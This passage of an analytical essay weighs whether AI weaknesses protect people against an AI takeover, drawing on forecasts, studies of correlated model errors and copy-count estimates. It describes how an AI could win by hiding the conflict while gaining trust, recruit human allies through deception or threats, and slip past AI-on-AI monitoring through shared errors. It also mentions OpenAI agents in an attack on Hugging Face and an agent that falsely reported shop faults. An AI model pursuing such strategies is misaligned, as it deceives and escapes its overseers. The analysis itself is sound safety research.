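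He also doubts that a flawed system could simply wait until it was strong enough. Other developers would keep building AI systems, and a more powerful one with different goals might soon make the flawed system's plan impossible. Some systems would therefore act too early and fail. After one failed attempt, people would watch AI systems more closely, tighten security and spend more on safety research, which would make the next attempt harder. In his account, humanity wins if the difficulty of a takeover rises faster than AI abilities.

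One commenter replied that such a warning might be worthless. An AI system might act early because it expects stronger systems to replace it soon. People would then have little time to use the warning if those systems were dangerous too, and no need for it if they were safe. This argument seems too simple, because the system might not know which to expect, and even a few months' warning could be enough to improve security or stop building more powerful systems. A better objection is that people do not always recognise a warning. OpenAI, for example, failed to recognise one before the attack on Hugging Face.

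Another forum writer thinks that an AI system's overall abilities matter less than whether it is better at winning the conflict. He was answering Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had argued that intelligence and dominance are different things, since politicians often have staff who are cleverer than they are. The forum writer agrees that people also win conflicts through money, connections, trust and ruthlessness. But he thinks AI systems have other advantages, such as speed and the ability to copy themselves, and that these could be enough to win.

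Whoever is better at winning a conflict will usually win it, but we can't infer from this which weaknesses are harmless. By any ordinary measure, KataGo was better at Go than every human alive, yet it lost to Pelrine because he knew of a weakness he could exploit. Against an opponent who can find and use weaknesses, being better at the conflict includes not having any that the opponent can use.

The forum writer's more worrying suggestion is that an AI system could win by hiding the conflict. It would do what people wanted, become useful, and let them hand over more and more control. People who saw no opponent would have no reason to look for weaknesses to exploit. They would still find many of its mistakes, because businesses want products that work. But AI systems already make so many strange mistakes that people might take a sign of a failed plan for an ordinary bug.

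## What other differences between humans and AI systems change the conclusion?

The early humans who wiped out most large animals could live without them, but an AI system that wiped out the people who run power stations and chip factories would probably stop working before long. AI systems differ from early humans in several other ways. Some of these differences mean that gaps in an AI system's abilities protect people more than human weaknesses protected animals, and others mean that they protect people less.

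### Dependence on people

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that a group of AI systems would be self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would have to keep the electricity on and replace whatever broke. To keep growing, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers and build new power stations.

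AI systems clearly can't sustain themselves without humans today. Cotra debated when they might with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee (not the Lee who wrote about engineers and strategists) in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* She guesses that tens of millions of people keep AI running, but thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years.

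Cotra and Timothy Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks software limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do. Lee doubts that anyone can soon build a robot hand as good as a human one, or a robot that runs for years without expensive repairs. He also thinks AI systems would lack unwritten knowledge. He suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left their machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of work because automating it is profitable.

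Both forecasts are guesses, but nobody disputes that AI depends on people now. That dependence protects people from extinction more than from takeover. A post by AI Impacts notes that an AI system that killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain would risk destroying itself. But one group can control another that it depends on, as humans do with the cattle they raise for food. Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse to help, and Cotra thinks AI systems might take over and stay in control while people still did essential physical work.

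The conclusion depends heavily on how many people AI would need. Refusal by tens of millions would be hard to overcome, but Cotra points out that AI might be able to coerce a few hundred or a few thousand people, or find that many volunteers. Timothy Lee expects the number to stay high because the work is spread around the world. A mine in Chile, for instance, needs someone on site.

People could also cut off an AI system's computing power. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a review of Carlsmith's report, Aschenbrenner (2021) suggested that a navy could stop chip shipments and that missiles could destroy data centres. Carlsmith replied that an AI system needs much less computing power to run than to train, so it might not need a large share of the world's supply to be dangerous. It could hide, buy computing power or persuade people to provide it, and governments might not agree on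 when to act. His objections are stronger for a system that has already spread than for one that still runs on its developer's computers, as OpenAI's agents did.

### A late start with a large library

People took hundreds of thousands of years to develop their current workarounds for cognitive weaknesses. Grace describes what human-level intelligence achieves without a society: "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." AI agents have existed for only a few years, so if they had to invent everything themselves, most of their weaknesses would probably protect people for a long time.

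AI systems start with much of what humanity has written down. A model can read about double-entry bookkeeping and controlled trials, and it can use a calculator instead of doing long division. This is probably the biggest reason not to be reassured by how long humans took to develop these methods and tools.

The workarounds that AI systems inherit from people help most with weaknesses that people share. People write notes because they forget things, and notes help a forgetful AI agent too. But people don't normally obey instructions hidden in a web page, so they never had to invent a remedy for doing so. Human workarounds may offer little help with weaknesses peculiar to AI, and AI systems and their developers have had only a short time to find their own remedies.

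Some knowledge is also missing from the library. Grace points out that a factory's owner can use its designers' ideas without knowing what they were. An AI system might get the same benefit, but only with access to the factory. She also notes that AI systems generally don't earn wages, and that what they discover while working goes mostly to their owners and to society. An AI system could therefore do much useful research without building up knowledge or money of its own.

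Reading about a workaround also doesn't remove the waiting it involves. Faster thinking would not have produced the heart-drug trial's results much sooner.

### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

Condorcet's theorem implies that larger groups make better decisions, but it applies only if their members make independent errors. Researchers have measured language models' errors and found them far from independent.

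*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although they had no publicly known connection.

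Newer tests have found similar problems. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed on the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems (5.2%). A calculation based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only about 2%, so looking at pairs can understate how often all the models fail at once. But 17 problems is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

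Having several models write the same program helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave twelve models 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

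Human programmers also make the same mistakes as each other, as Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge, but the difference between humans and AI may be larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together perfectly. The study takes its typical range for human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3, from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

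If N forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number of forecasters = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

A hundred people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 4.8 independent forecasters, compared with only 1.3 for a hundred AI models with a correlation of 0.77.

Shared errors should make a large group of AI systems worse at noticing its own bad plans, which helps people. This matters more for questions the group can't quickly test, such as how a government will react to a threat. When an agent can run its program and see it crash, it doesn't need another agent to point out the failure.

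But people also use AI to check AI, and shared errors weaken those checks. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded another, it often marked a wrong answer as correct because it would have given the same wrong answer. Aschenbrenner hoped that competing AI systems would keep each other under control, since it seemed unlikely that they would all become dangerous in the same way. Carlsmith answered that they might all do so because nobody had worked out how to make such systems safe. Shared errors therefore protect people from some AI plans but make it riskier to rely on AI for defence.

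### Copying without forgetting

In Henrich's model of Tasmania, α is the loss from imperfect copying. An exact copy of an AI model loses nothing, so α becomes zero and even a tiny population would keep all its skills.

A commenter in a forum debate about human intelligence argued that if humans became powerful mainly by passing on knowledge, AI systems should have a much bigger advantage, because they can pass it on far better. Teaching a student to match an exceptional expert is very hard, but copying an AI expert is easy. Another participant replied that people could still control whether copies communicate, and could get useful work from copies they kept apart. OpenAI tried and failed to keep its agents apart before the attack on Hugging Face, although better security might have worked.

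However, exact copying works only for what a model learned in training. Agents use notes to share what they learn on the job, and notes are easier to misunderstand. Sharing also spreads mistakes, such as the OpenAI agents' false belief about the scoring.

### How many copies, and how fast?

Humans needed many generations to become numerous, but a company can start another copy of a model as soon as it has a computer to run it on. Holden Karnofsky made a well-known estimate of how many copies might exist in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published in 2022. He imagined that around 2036 a company would train a system able to do more or less any mental work a person can do from a computer. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ basic calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing power used for training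 could run:

10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 300 million copies for a year

That is roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky argued that this many AI systems could defeat humanity if they worked together, even with only ordinary human abilities.

Since then, developers have found that models often do better when they use more computing power for each answer. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that this could reduce how many copies run at once. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, his 300 million copies would become 30 million.

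On the other hand, computing power has grown quickly. OpenAI's grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to an estimated 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The Epoch AI article *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) compares how much text OpenAI's models could process with how much a person reads, thinks and writes in a day. It gives a figure of about 7 million "digital workers", although its summary gives tens of millions. Both figures cover only tasks that AI could already do.

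Forecasts for the next few years emphasize speed more. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027, a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei describes millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, though he adds that the physical world might slow them down.

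Waiting for experiments can severely limit the benefit of faster thinking. Suppose a project needs 30 days of thinking and 300 days of waiting for experiments. Thinking 50 times as fast shortens it from 330 days to just under 301. Hacking involves much less waiting, so speed should help more there.

Karnofsky's estimate suggests that AI systems could become very numerous, but it assumes that each copy has roughly human abilities. If a model can't do one essential step, seven million copies of it can't either. More copies help when they can divide up the work or when each has a separate chance of success, but correlated errors make the second case less common.

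### Help from people

People may do things for AI systems that the systems cannot do themselves. An AI system without a body can pay someone to visit a building or repair a machine. A customer who follows its advice may provide a signature or a bank account without being recruited as an ally. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could also recruit allies through deception, threats or honest promises of better treatment later. These allies might rent servers in their own names, which would make it harder for the authorities to notice the AI systems' activity.

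Timothy Lee can imagine AI running a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions exactly. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do the same work, though he doubts people would accept it. They might accept something less extreme. Carlsmith compares AI systems to extremely clever chimpanzees that people employ because they are so profitable, despite knowing that they seek power.

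There is plenty of evidence that people will help AI systems with ordinary work, but very little about whether they would help with a takeover. A helper who understood the plan might tell the police. Grace adds that employers have a reason to choose people over AI for important jobs if they cannot tell whether the AI is trustworthy. That would leave an AI system with fewer people to direct and less access to money and information.

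### Weaknesses that disappear

Doctors' trouble with the Harvard question lasted for decades, but an AI weakness can disappear with the next version. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, for example, Gemini overtook the average person between one version and the next. Anyone relying on that weakness for protection would have had to test the new model to find out it was gone.

Not every weakness disappears so quickly. GPT-5, for example, was no better than GPT-4 at storing long-term memories. These weaknesses usually persist until developers fix them, and developers could decide not to fix one if doing so would be dangerous. But companies have little reason to leave a useful ability out of a product, and a government might struggle to stop all of them from adding it. A capability gap is therefore more useful as temporary protection than as lasting protection.

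### What if AI stays uneven?

Toner thinks AI might keep improving and still be surprisingly bad at important things. In her 2025 talk, she described models that got about half the questions right on a test of PhD-level science but struggled to count how often two lines crossed. She also described an AI agent that couldn't click the right button in an online shop and wrongly reported that the shop had technical faults.

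These particular problems may already be out of date, but Toner expects others, partly because much of what people know at work is hard to put into a form that a model can read. A programmer can give an AI system all the code for a project, but one of Toner's colleagues at Georgetown manages research grants using awkward websites, outdated instructions and knowledge of whom to phone. Solving that problem at Georgetown might not help much at another university.

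Toner also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate mental work from physical work. Her husband is a chemist who builds parts for his own experiments, and someone in his lab had taped a takeaway container to the equipment. A scientist could advise him by video call, but the best adviser would probably have spent decades doing that kind of tinkering, experience that an AI system might lack even if it had read every chemistry paper.

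If she is right, teams of people and AI systems, sometimes called centaurs, could stay useful for a long time because people would cover AI's weaknesses. Chess shows that this might not last. Human-computer teams were once stronger than computers alone, but today a person who overrules the computer is more likely to do harm than good. However, chess may be a poor guide to work such as running a university's grant system, which is much harder to represent in a computer.

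Centaurs might make it easier to keep AI under control. Toner thinks their survival would be a good sign for methods that use some AI systems to monitor and restrict untrusted ones. But people might also remain in charge while relying on AI for advice. When Toner asked the audience at an AI conference who used AI for advice on important things in their life or work, nearly everyone raised a hand. A show of hands at an AI conference is weak evidence about the public. Still, a president or chief executive who always follows an AI system's advice provides less protection than people might expect from their job title.

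Toner expects uneven AI to be disruptive partly because the order in which abilities arrive could decide which companies and countries become powerful, and therefore who controls what developers build next. For example, AI that became excellent at hacking before it was good at defending computers would create different dangers from AI that developed in the opposite order. She calls these implications tentative. Her argument is a reason to expect some of AI's weaknesses to last, but it doesn't show that the lasting ones will be those that protect people.

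The table compares the differences. "More" means that a difference makes AI weaknesses more protective than human weaknesses were, and "less" means the opposite.

| Difference | Direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs | More, especially against extinction | Strong for today, weak on how long it will last |
| AI has had less time to build workarounds | More, mainly for weaknesses people don't share | Moderate |
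| AI models make the same mistakes | More when AI systems check their own plans, less when people use AI to guard AI | Strong for test questions and code, weak for long plans |
| AI starts with humanity's written knowledge | Less | Strong for written knowledge, weak for practical skill |
| AI can copy what it learns exactly | Less | Strong for copying a trained model, weaker for learning during work |
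| AI can run fast and in large numbers | Less, unless every copy has the same bottleneck | Moderate, with very uncertain numbers |
| People can fill AI's gaps | Less, unless they refuse | Strong for ordinary work, weak for takeover |
| New versions can remove weaknesses | Less | Strong for some abilities, but others have lasted |
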